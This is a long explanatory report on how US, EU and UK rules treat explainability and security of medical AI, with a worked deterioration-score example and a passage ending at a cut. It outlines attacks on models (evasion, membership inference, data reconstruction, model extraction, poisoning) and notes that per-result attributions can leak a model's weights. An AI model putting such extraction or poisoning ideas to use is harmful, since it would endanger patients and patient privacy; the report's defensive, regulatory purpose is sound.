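# Explainability requirements for medical AI and the security cost of revealing how models work

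## What an explanation of a medical AI system contains

Medical AI systems take in data about a patient, such as a scan, a heart tracing or blood results, and return something a clinician can act on. Regulators want the people who rely on these systems to be able to understand them, and they also want the systems to withstand attack. These aims can conflict, because some of the information that helps a doctor understand a model can also help an outsider copy it, mislead it or work out whose records it was trained on. The word "explanation" covers several quite different kinds of information, and how serious the conflict is depends on which kinds are disclosed.

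### Clinical AI and its code

Most authorised medical AI analyses images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Imaging tools made up nearly 80 percent of the FDA's list of AI devices as of its December 2025 update, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). A typical product marks a suspected bleed on a head scan or moves that scan to the front of the radiologist's queue.

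Risk scores work on the patient's record instead. They take age, vital signs and laboratory results and return the probability of an event, such as a cardiac arrest in the next day. Treatment-suggestion systems propose a drug or a dose. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text, such as a summary of the record, a draft letter or an answer to a clinical question. The Congressional Research Service found no sign, as of June 2026, that the FDA had authorised any device built on generative AI, which includes language models. In August the FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate such devices, and in November it was still planning its policy (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The agency regulates only software that meets the legal definition of a device, so its list does not cover all the AI that hospitals use.

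In older decision-support software, programmers wrote the medical rules into the code, so anyone who could read it could find the rule behind a given alert. The code of a deep neural network specifies layers of multiplications and additions instead of medical rules, and it would look much the same for a network that finds tumours as for one that sorts photographs of dogs. The two networks differ in their weights, the numbers (often millions of them) by which they multiply their inputs at each step. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting each one in whichever direction reduces the error on past cases. No individual weight represents a medical finding such as fever or a shadow on the lung.

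The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, contrasts a simple decision tree, which a user can generally follow, with a deep network, which a user may be unable to fully understand "even with comprehensive information on its inputs, nodes, and weights". Publishing all of a deep network's weights would therefore reveal the entire model but explain very little to a doctor.

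### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Lawyers and computer scientists use terms such as "transparency" and "explanation" loosely, and often interchangeably. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* (Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert, 2022) reviews ten European Union laws that require transparency and finds that none of them defines it. The paper proposes treating transparency as the umbrella term, with explanation, documentation and record-keeping as ways to achieve it.

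*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, issued jointly by the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts, defines transparency as how clearly a device's maker communicates appropriate information to the relevant audiences. That information covers the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached an output. The document defines explainability as the degree to which a person can understand that logic.

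Transparency means giving the right people usable information about a system's purpose, data, performance and limits. Explainability is the narrower ability to say, in terms a person can follow, why a system gave a particular output. A product can be transparent in most respects but barely explainable. For example, its maker might publish thorough accuracy figures for every age group but be unable to say why the product flagged a particular patient.

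Developers can make a model explainable in two ways. They can build an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly, such as a short scoring rule or a small decision tree. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as readable as an ordinary clinical score. Or they can keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has run. Because that method is separate from the model, its explanation can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed, and researchers disagree about how often post-hoc methods achieve it.

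Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation ranks the inputs that matter most across all patients, while a local explanation lists the inputs that mattered for one patient. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, illustrate the difference with laboratory tests. Doctors know which chemical reactions a blood test relies on, but they cannot explain why one sample gave a particular value. For an AI system, a developer can often provide both kinds of explanation. Amann and colleagues think a global explanation may be enough for some uses, depending on the risk, while others will need a local one as a safeguard.

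### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a score to predict which ward patients will deteriorate. This invented score has three inputs: age, heart rate and blood lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen. The developers have standardised each input, so that 0 is the average patient and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The score is

z = −2 + 0.5 · age + 1.2 · lactate + 0.8 · heart rate

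Here z is the log-odds of deterioration, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns it into a probability. The average patient has z = −2 and a probability of about 0.12. A patient who is somewhat old, with a very high lactate and a fast pulse, has the values (1, 2, 1). This gives z = −2 + 0.5 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 1.7 and a probability of about 0.85.

| Input | Patient's value | Weight | Contribution to z | Value that would, on its own, bring the probability to one half |
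|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.4 |
| Lactate | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.58 |
| Heart rate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.125 |

The fourth column is a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that shows how much each input contributed to the output. The contributions add up to 3.7, the difference between the average patient's −2 and this patient's 1.7. Lactate accounts for about two thirds of that difference. The raised lactate multiplies this patient's odds of deteriorating by about 11, the heart rate by a little over 2, and age by about 1.6.

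The last column can be used to construct a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. If the hospital raises an alarm at a probability of one half, the alarm goes off when z reaches 0. With age and heart rate held fixed, that happens at a lactate of 0.7 / 1.2, or about 0.58. The explanation would be that this patient would not have triggered the alarm if their lactate had been just under 0.58 instead of 2. Heart rate would have to fall much further to have the same effect, and age even further.

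The "smallest" change depends on how the designer chooses to measure distance, though. By straight-line distance across all three inputs, reaching the threshold by slightly lowering each input takes a smaller change than lowering lactate alone (1.11 standard deviations against 1.42). But one of those inputs is age, which a patient can't lower, so counterfactual methods usually rule out changes to inputs like it.

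Both explanations describe the score but not the patient's physiology. They don't show that lowering lactate with a drug would prevent the deterioration, since high lactate may only be a sign of the underlying problem. Cinà and colleagues make the general point that explanation methods reveal causes only if the model is causal.

### Models that are not linear

In the score above, unlike in a deep network, each input adds the same amount whatever the other inputs are. Suppose the developers add one more term, 0.6 · lactate · heart rate, because the two together are more alarming than either alone. The new term adds 1.2, which raises the same patient's z to 2.9 and the probability to about 0.95. It is not obvious which of the two inputs should get credit for the 1.2.

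SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method, settles this with a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Start from the average patient and switch the inputs to this patient's values one at a time, noting how far z moves at each step. If lactate goes before heart rate, lactate moves z by 2.4 and heart rate then moves it by 2.0. If heart rate goes first, it moves z by only 0.8, and lactate then moves it by 3.6. SHAP averages over every possible order. Lactate gets 3.0, heart rate 1.4 and age 0.5, and the total of 4.9 again matches the distance from −2 to 2.9. In symbols, with n inputs, the share of input i is

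φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the rest have average ones. (In practice SHAP fills in the rest from a sample of reference patients.) On the original linear score the formula gives back 0.5, 2.4 and 0.8.

The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs make 8 combinations and 30 make more than a billion, so the software has to sample combinations or use shortcuts that work for a particular kind of model. In its general form, SHAP only requires running the model many times, without any knowledge of how it works inside.

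For images, developers usually draw the attribution as a saliency map, in which the brightest areas mark the pixels that mattered most. The simplest version uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel gets brighter. Software can compute the gradient for every pixel in a single pass backwards through the network, from the output to the image. In the linear score, the gradient is the list of weights, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8. The lactate weight measures how sensitive the output is to lactate, whereas the lactate attribution of 2.4 also reflects how abnormal this patient's lactate is. Some methods therefore multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the output falls. The gradient methods require the network's weights, but the patch method requires only running the network repeatedly.

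A saliency map is harder to interpret than a list of named inputs. Cinà and colleagues point out that a single pixel has no meaning of its own. If the map highlights a region where a doctor recognises a kidney, the doctor still cannot tell whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. If an attribution singles out body-mass index and glucose, the doctor can agree or disagree with those specific inputs.

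Counterfactuals also work for deep networks, but no one can calculate the threshold by hand. A program searches for it by changing the inputs step by step until the output flips, penalising large or impossible changes.

None of these methods fits language models neatly. A chatbot will give reasons for its answer when a doctor asks, but those reasons are more output from the same model and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

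### Three layers of disclosure

The information a maker can disclose about a medical AI system falls into three layers, and people arguing about "opening the black box" often switch from one to another.

An explanation of a single result, such as an attribution, a saliency map or a counterfactual, appears next to the output and is meant to help the clinician decide whether to accept that output for that patient. It should prevent over-reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong and the clinician's own judgement would have been right.

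The product's documentation describes the system as a whole, and includes the instructions for use and a summary of the clinical tests. Some products also have a model card, a short standardised summary of what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The FDA draft does not require a model card but contains a completed example for an imaginary network that screens heart tracings for "Disease X". In the example, the developers trained the network on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 more from five health systems. It detects 87 percent of the patients who have the disease and correctly clears 83 percent of those who do not. Of the patients it flags, 56 percent have the disease.

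A hospital can use those figures to estimate how often the system's flags would be correct among its own patients. The 56 percent applies to a group in which one patient in five is ill. In a clinic where one patient in fifty has the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 9 percent of the flags correct. However, a reader could not use the example to explain any individual result or to rebuild the network. The draft asks for the general class of model (here a convolutional neural network, which is suited to images and signals) and tells manufacturers to leave trade secrets and patient identifiers out of the public summary.

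The model internals are the architecture, weights and gradients. Developers have them, as does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. Researchers need them to study which parts of a network are responsible for which behaviour (mechanistic interpretability), but clinicians on a ward round do not need them.

The layers of an explanation stay fairly distinct for a deep network but not for a very simple model. Anyone who sees an attribution of 2.4 beside a lactate of 2 can divide 2.4 by 2 to get the lactate weight, 1.2. The explanation for a single patient therefore reveals all three weights of the deterioration score.

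Each layer can also go to a different audience. Kiseleva and colleagues distinguish between what developers must know themselves, what they must tell healthcare professionals, and what patients should hear before they consent to treatment. A maker could give a regulator far more than it prints in the manual.

### Access and attacks

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge of the system, who can perhaps send it inputs and see the answers. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the architecture and the training data. In medical AI, the practical difference is that a black-box attacker can only query the model, while a white-box attacker also has its internals.

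People who work on explanation use "black-box model" and "white-box model" differently from people who work on security. They call a model black-box if it is opaque and white-box if a person can read it. A deep network with published weights is therefore a black box to a doctor, even though security researchers would call it a white box because an attacker can inspect its weights.

The main attacks are these:

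- Evasion alters an input slightly so that the model gives a wrong output, through a search much like the one for a counterfactual.
- Membership inference works out whether a given person's record was in the training data, which is itself a disclosure if all the records came from, for instance, an HIV clinic.
- Data reconstruction recovers the content of training records.
- Model extraction rebuilds a model, or a close copy, from its answers.
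- Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model before anyone uses it.

Differential privacy is the best-known formal defence against the attacks on patient records. It adds noise to set a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what is released. The FDA draft suggests it to manufacturers, among other safeguards, and warns that it can reduce accuracy.

NIST recognises a range of "gray-box" attackers between the two extremes, who might know the architecture but not the weights. Someone who receives a feature attribution with every answer similarly knows more about the model than the answers alone would reveal, but less than the weights would.

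## What regulators require on explanation and on security

Regulators in the United States and the European Union already impose security duties on makers of medical AI. None of the rules described below yet requires makers to explain each result to the clinician who reads it. Most of what regulators have published on explanation is either guidance or law that will not apply to devices until 2028.

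Manufacturers must follow statutes and regulations, but FDA guidance is not legally binding. The word "should" in a guidance document marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach if it still meets the underlying law. Companies tend to follow guidance anyway because it describes what FDA reviewers expect to find in an application.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's fullest treatment of explanation is its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it had not finalized by early December 2026. The agency put the final version on a second-tier list in its plans for fiscal 2026. On 2 October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version was now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of advice on generative AI.

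In the draft, the FDA defines transparency much as its joint principles with Canada and Britain do, but adds that people must be able to act on the information. Most of the transparency information it asks for belongs in the product's documentation. The labelling should state that the device uses AI, what data it takes in, what its output means and how much of the task it automates. It should describe the architecture at a high level and say where the training data came from. Performance figures should come with confidence intervals and with separate results by sex, age, race, disease severity, hospital and equipment. The maker should also list known limitations, such as a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of the disease.

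Binding federal regulations require that a prescription device's labelling let a practitioner use the device safely. The FDA suggests that information about the model is one way to meet this requirement, but the detailed list of what to include for AI devices is only a recommendation.

The agency says much less about explanations of single results. It accepts that explainability tools and visualisations, such as saliency maps, can make a device more transparent and raise a user's confidence in an output. But it warns that poorly designed or untested ones "could also significantly mislead users". It therefore asks makers who include such a tool to test it on the people who will use it, though it does not ask makers to include one.

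The FDA also reports, without citing a study, that transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, and it mentions research in which model cards raised trust. Neither finding shows that users get better at catching the device's mistakes. The agency also cautions in the draft that telling users about a significant clinical risk, such as poor performance in one group of patients, may not be enough to control it.

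The application that goes to the FDA itself contains far more than the labelling. The agency wants a description of the model detailed enough for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". That includes the architecture, the input features, the model parameters, the training settings and the way the developers chose any alarm threshold. Someone who obtained this description would have little need for a model extraction attack. (The draft does not spell out whether "model parameters" means every weight of a deep network.)

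The public receives much less information. Regulations require makers to publish a summary for most authorised devices, with enough detail to show why the FDA authorised the product. For AI devices, the draft adds the class of model, the size and source of the datasets, the demographics of the patients in them, the uncertainty of the predictions and any plan for updates. The summary excludes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and patient identifiers.

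### Decision-support software that escapes device regulation

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act gave some software makers a stronger reason to explain their products. It removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, which exempts that software from the FDA's device rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the final guidance on which products qualify for this exemption.

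The FDA revised that guidance twice in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that the previous version, from 2022, added conditions with no basis in the statute. The agency replaced it on 6 January without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of that size in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current version, dated 29 January.

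The statute sets four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients or their carers remains a device.
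- It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition gives manufacturers a financial reason to explain their products. A manufacturer that meets all four conditions avoids the cost and delay of FDA review. A manufacturer that would rather not explain its product can still sell it by going through that review.

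The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by stating who the software is for, which patients it covers, what inputs it uses and how good the data must be. They should also explain in plain language the software's general approach, the data behind it and the results of the clinical studies that tested it. The FDA expects this explanation even when the software is proprietary, but a summary of methods and studies does not reveal the model's weights.

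The FDA also advises that the output flag missing or corrupted values for the individual patient, and it thinks seeing how the software applied its logic to that patient helps clinicians. This is easy to provide if the software matches patients to a practice guideline, since the maker can show which of the guideline's criteria the patient met.

It is less clear what a maker would have to show about a deep network. The FDA lists AI among the approaches that a maker may summarise, so an opaque model is not automatically excluded. But the agency says in its 2025 draft that users of complex networks may be unable to verify independently whether a recommendation is appropriate. If so, a summary of the training data and test results might not satisfy the statute, which refers to the basis for the recommendations. The FDA has not settled the question in either document.

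The hypothetical deterioration score from the previous section uses heart rate as an input. If a nurse records heart rate at intervals, the score can meet the first condition, because the FDA does not generally treat separate point-in-time measurements as a pattern. If the score uses a continuous trace from a bedside monitor, it fails that condition and is a device.

Suppose the score uses the nurse's readings. A doctor can read all three weights and check the sum by hand, so few models are easier to review. The score would probably still be a device, because it warns of an emergency. The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the fourth condition, since the professional is unlikely to have time to review it. Similarly, the agency would not regulate a score that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test,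 but would regulate the same score if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

The FDA's concern here is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Clinicians may follow wrong advice, the over-reliance defined earlier, or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. The agency says this tendency grows under time pressure. Covington notes that the January revision moved time-critical decisions to the fourth condition. The FDA now treats urgency as a reason why even a good explanation cannot serve its purpose.

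The January revision also relaxed the third condition. The FDA still holds that software which gives a single specific output, instead of a list of options, directs the professional's judgement and is therefore a device. But it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change applies to the cardiovascular score.

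Imaging software fails the first condition, so it cannot use the exemption. Most of the AI that the agency has authorised would therefore have been regulated even with a better explanation.

### Section 524B and device cybersecurity

American law is firmer on security than on explanation. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) describes section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. The section covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. Most AI products that run on a hospital network would fit that description.

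The maker of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the product goes on sale. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the product's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. If required information is missing, the FDA can put the application on hold during technical screening, according to Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance*.

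Congress requires disclosure of a software bill of materials to improve security. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, anyone with the list can immediately tell which devices contain it. An attacker could use the same list to choose which flaws to try. The list doesn't help explain a model, however, because it includes the software library that runs a network but not what the network has learned.

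The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) sets out how the agency wants makers to design and document secure devices. This final guidance, from February, replaced a June 2025 version. RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* attributes the update largely to new quality-system rules that had taken effect two days earlier. The recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out, but the duties in section 524B are.

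Section 524B is not specific to AI, so makers have to refer to the January 2025 draft for AI-specific threats. The draft names seven risks that an attack could cause. Four are attacks that the previous section introduced under slightly different names: data poisoning, evasion, leakage of sensitive data, and "model inversion/stealing", which covers both copying a model and inferring details from it. The other three, overfitting, bias and performance drift, are ordinary faults of machine learning, but an attacker could cause them deliberately, for example by shifting the input data slightly over a long period.

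The FDA asks makers to run at least fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Neither would ordinarily show whether a model's answers reveal the records it was trained on. The FDA's draft recommends access controls, encryption and removing identifying details from the data to protect against leakage. Its list of threats does not name membership inference. The draft does suggest differential privacy, but as a defence against forged training data.

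Under Section 524B, companies that ask the FDA to authorise a device must submit a bill of materials and a plan for fixing security flaws. Decision-support software that meets the four conditions for exemption is not a device, so its maker does not have to submit either. The products that must show clinicians the most about how they reach their recommendations therefore receive the least security scrutiny from the agency. Hospitals that use them must still follow other laws, such as the federal rules on the security of health records.

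### The health-IT rule on source attributes

Another American rule covers AI in electronic health records, whether or not the FDA would class that AI as a device. The federal health department certifies health-record software, and Medicare payment programmes give hospitals strong financial reasons to buy certified products. The department's HTI-1 regulation took effect in 2024. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified products to let users see 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool they supply.

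The attributes resemble a long model card. They cover what the tool predicts, who should use it and on which patients, and which uses the developer warns against. They also include the training data, whether the tool uses inputs such as race, how the developer checked for fairness, how the tool performed on outside data, and when the developer will next update it. The rule does not require developers to explain individual predictions or disclose the model's weights. If a hospital buys a tool from a company other than the developer of its record software, the software must provide a place to enter the same information, but the software's developer does not have to obtain it.

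In December 2025 the department proposed removing the source-attribute requirement as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. The removal may have become final since then, so the rule's current status is worth checking. Without the requirement, a predictive tool built into a health record but outside the device definition would have no federal documentation duty of this kind. Its maker would still need to show clinicians the basis for its advice to keep the tool outside that definition.

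### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made both explanation and security legal requirements. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

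Article 13 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "deployers" to interpret their output and use it appropriately. For a medical device, the deployer is usually the hospital. Instructions for use must state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A maker might therefore comply even if its device doesn't explain individual results, provided that clinicians can interpret the output in some other way.

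Article 14 requires the system's design to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article mentions taking interpretation tools into account but doesn't require any particular one. It comes closer than Article 13 to requiring an explanation for the clinician at the moment of decision, but training and a clear display could also satisfy it.

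Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and "confidentiality attacks", a term broad enough to include membership inference. The FDA's draft guidance overlaps with much of this, but Article 15 is legally binding.

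None of these articles requires a company to publish its model internals, but authorities and assessors can see more than hospitals can. The technical documentation a maker prepares for them must describe the system's general logic and main design choices. The outside body that assesses a device may also ask for the trained model and its parameters, but only when other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

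### The new dates and the overlap with device law

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The original date for regulated products was 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. The trade association MedTech Europe gives it as August 2026, which was the Act's general starting date.

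The EU delayed the rules because the technical standards, assessment systems and European Commission guidelines were not ready, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The standards matter a great deal for Article 13 because engineers cannot measure whether a system is "sufficiently transparent" from that phrase alone.

Under the Act's grace period, a system that reaches the market before the rules apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Some AI devices that hospitals use in 2029 may therefore never have had to meet Articles 13 to 15. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified who can benefit from the grace period.

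Device makers had wanted a more basic change, with the EU regulating their AI through device law alone. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the negotiators did not agree to this. Devices remain subject to both the AI Act and the device regulations, while machinery got a carve-out. However, the Commission can limit how the AI Act applies where a sector's own law has similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

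Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would revise the device regulations to make them the main framework for AI devices. If legislators adopt the revision before August 2028, Articles 13 to 15 in their present form might never apply to devices.

Until then, the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 governs these products. It requires makers to take information security into account when developing software, and to state the IT security measures the software needs to run as intended. It has no provision on explaining individual outputs. The EU's position in December 2026 therefore resembles the American one, with security duties in force and explanation duties still to come.

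### Article 86 and the right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A patient would send the request to the hospital, which would not have to provide a feature attribution or any other technical account of the model.

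But the Article 86 right to an explanation applies only to systems listed in Annex III. Most medical devices are classed as high-risk through device law instead, so the right does not cover them. If an AI tool misread a patient's scan, the patient could not rely on Article 86 to demand an explanation.

Annex III does list a few uses connected with healthcare, including systems for triaging emergency patients, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and systems that set prices for health insurance. A device that is also an emergency triage system would fall under Article 86. It is less clear whether that includes software that moves a suspected bleed to the front of a radiologist's queue, since the software ranks scans, not patients arriving at an emergency department. The right is unlikely to have much practical effect before December 2027, when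 the high-risk rules begin to apply to Annex III systems.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is still reviewing its rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices there, published an expert commission's recommendations on 10 September 2026. One of the three chapters in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) deals with trust, transparency and predictability. The others cover regulation over a product's whole life and the division of responsibility across the health system.

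The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that the people they consulted mostly accepted AI in healthcare and argued about how to use it. Patients, carers and the public consistently stressed human oversight, and those consulted also wanted accountability to remain clear. A system that clinicians cannot question would make both harder to achieve, although neither wish amounts to a demand for technical explanations.

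The commission's recommendations are not binding until the government or the MHRA acts on them. The current law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, predates modern machine learning and has no provision on explaining AI outputs. The transparency principles that the MHRA issued with the FDA and the Canadian regulator are voluntary.

### Which layer each rule reaches

The table compares the American and European rules on the three layers of disclosure: the explanation of a single result, the product's documentation and the model internals.

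| Rule | Force in December 2026 | What it reaches | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Draft, not binding | Documentation | Users and the public |
| | | A description close to the internals | The FDA |
| Decision-support exemption | Binding statute, with non-binding FDA guidance on its meaning | Documentation, and to some extent the single result | Clinicians |
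| Section 524B | Binding statute | Software components and security plans | The FDA |
| Health-IT source attributes | Regulation that the department proposed in 2025 to remove | Documentation | Users of certified health records |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Adopted, but not applicable to devices until August 2028 | Documentation, and the means to interpret a result | Hospitals and clinicians |
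| AI Act, Article 15 | Same as Articles 13 and 14 | Security measures, with accuracy figures in the instructions | Hospitals, for the accuracy figures |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Adopted, but misses most devices | The single decision | The person affected |

No rule in the table requires companies to disclose model internals to clinicians or the public, so the objection that regulators are forcing companies to open up their models does not apply to these rules. The rules are vaguest about explanations of individual results. Each of these explanations could also help an outsider learn about the model, as the weights of the deterioration score showed.

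### Where one document asks for both

The FDA's draft asks for both transparency and security. Its cybersecurity section warns makers about model stealing and data leakage, and its transparency appendix discusses explainability tools and how they can mislead. Neither mentions that an explanation might help an attacker, and the appendix does not mention attackers at all.

The agency does recognise other conflicts of this kind. Training a model to resist evasion or using differential privacy can reduce its accuracy, and the agency asks makers to explain how they managed these trade-offs. It could have asked the same about explanations. If a maker wants to show a feature attribution beside every risk score, the agency asks it in the draft to test whether clinicians understand the display, but not whether someone could use a few thousand attributions to copy the model.

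The exclusion of trade secrets from the public summary does not fill this gap, because it protects information based on its commercial value rather than its usefulness to an attacker. A maker might publish the name of the public dataset it used to train its network, since that is no secret, even though the name could help someone trying to mislead the network. It can also withhold commercially sensitive details that would not help an attacker.

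The AI Act's transparency rules also cover security. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of cybersecurity that the maker has tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A hospital needs to know, for example, that a device is easier to attack when it accepts images from outside the building, but an attacker who obtained the instructions would learn this too. The Act requires an "appropriate" degree of transparency and an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but gives no method for deciding between them. Its confidentiality provisions restrict what authorities may do with the information they receive, which does not help a maker decide what to show a clinician.

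European data-protection law has a procedure for a related conflict, between explaining a decision and protecting trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the two interests. The ruling concerns trade secrets rather than attacks, and it covers decisions that a machine takes essentially alone, so it would not normally apply when a doctor decides with the help of AI.

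In practice, the FDA and the EU both manage the conflict between explanation and security by giving different information to different recipients. The regulator or assessor can see almost everything, the hospital gets the instructions, and in the US the public gets a summary. This works reasonably well for documentation and model internals, because a maker can prepare a different document for each reader. It does not work for on-screen explanations, because every user sees them with every result, including any user who is collecting them to copy the model.

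## The case that clinical AI must explain itself

Regulators largely allow makers to sell devices that do not explain their individual results. Amann and colleagues, a group of ethicists and medical researchers, think this is a mistake. They assess medical AI against four common principles of medical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They conclude that decision-support software that cannot explain itself endangers these values. They would accept accuracy alone only where no explanation is possible.

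This view rests on arguments about consent, contesting decisions, responsibility, bias and catching errors. All of them support "explainability", but they concern different people, who need different information.

### Informed consent

Patients can consent to a treatment only if they understand what it involves and what could go wrong. Amann and colleagues compare AI advice with an MRI scan, where the patient does not need to know every detail of how the scanner works but someone has to explain the core principles and the risks. They think a doctor should at least be able to say what data an AI system takes in, what it does with them, what it produces and how it learned from examples. The maker of a deep network could supply all of that in its documentation without explaining any individual result.

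Some medical decisions seem to need an explanation as well as an accurate recommendation. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, discusses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an accurate but opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor cannot say why that option came first, so the patient has no reasons to weigh and, on this argument, cannot give informed consent. The patient needs an explanation of this particular recommendation (a local explanation) that the doctor understands and can put into plain words.

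Gerdes would accept an approximate post-hoc explanation if researchers have also tested the system in real clinical use. She would ask for less when the stakes are low. Her example is an opaque algorithm that a Danish hospital uses to score knee arthritis, which helps staff prioritise patients referred for a scan by their family doctors.

A system designed to maximise survival may not suit a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. Amann and colleagues argue that patients need to know which variables most influence the system's output, so that they can judge, with a doctor's help, whether the system suits their priorities. Developers can disclose part of this in one sentence of the instructions, by stating which outcome they trained the system to predict.

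### The ability to contest a decision

A patient who disagrees with a diagnosis can ask for a second opinion. Ploug and Holm, whose work Gerdes reviews, propose a similar right to contest diagnoses that involve AI. To use it, patients would need to know what health data the system used, its risk of bias, its accuracy, and how much of the decision was left to a human. None of this information requires a feature attribution. Ploug and Holm say the right cannot extend so far that it makes medical AI impossible to develop or use.

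Gerdes doubts that patients could make much use of this information. Even someone trained in data science may not know enough medicine to judge whether the developers prepared a clinical dataset properly, and a sick person is already trying to absorb a diagnosis. She thinks the list would work better as a guide for the experts who assess AI systems for hospitals.

Patients are well placed to spot a mistake in their own record, such as a drug they have never taken. A list of the facts the system used would let them do so, and it would not need to include any of the model's weights.

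### Responsibility when harm occurs

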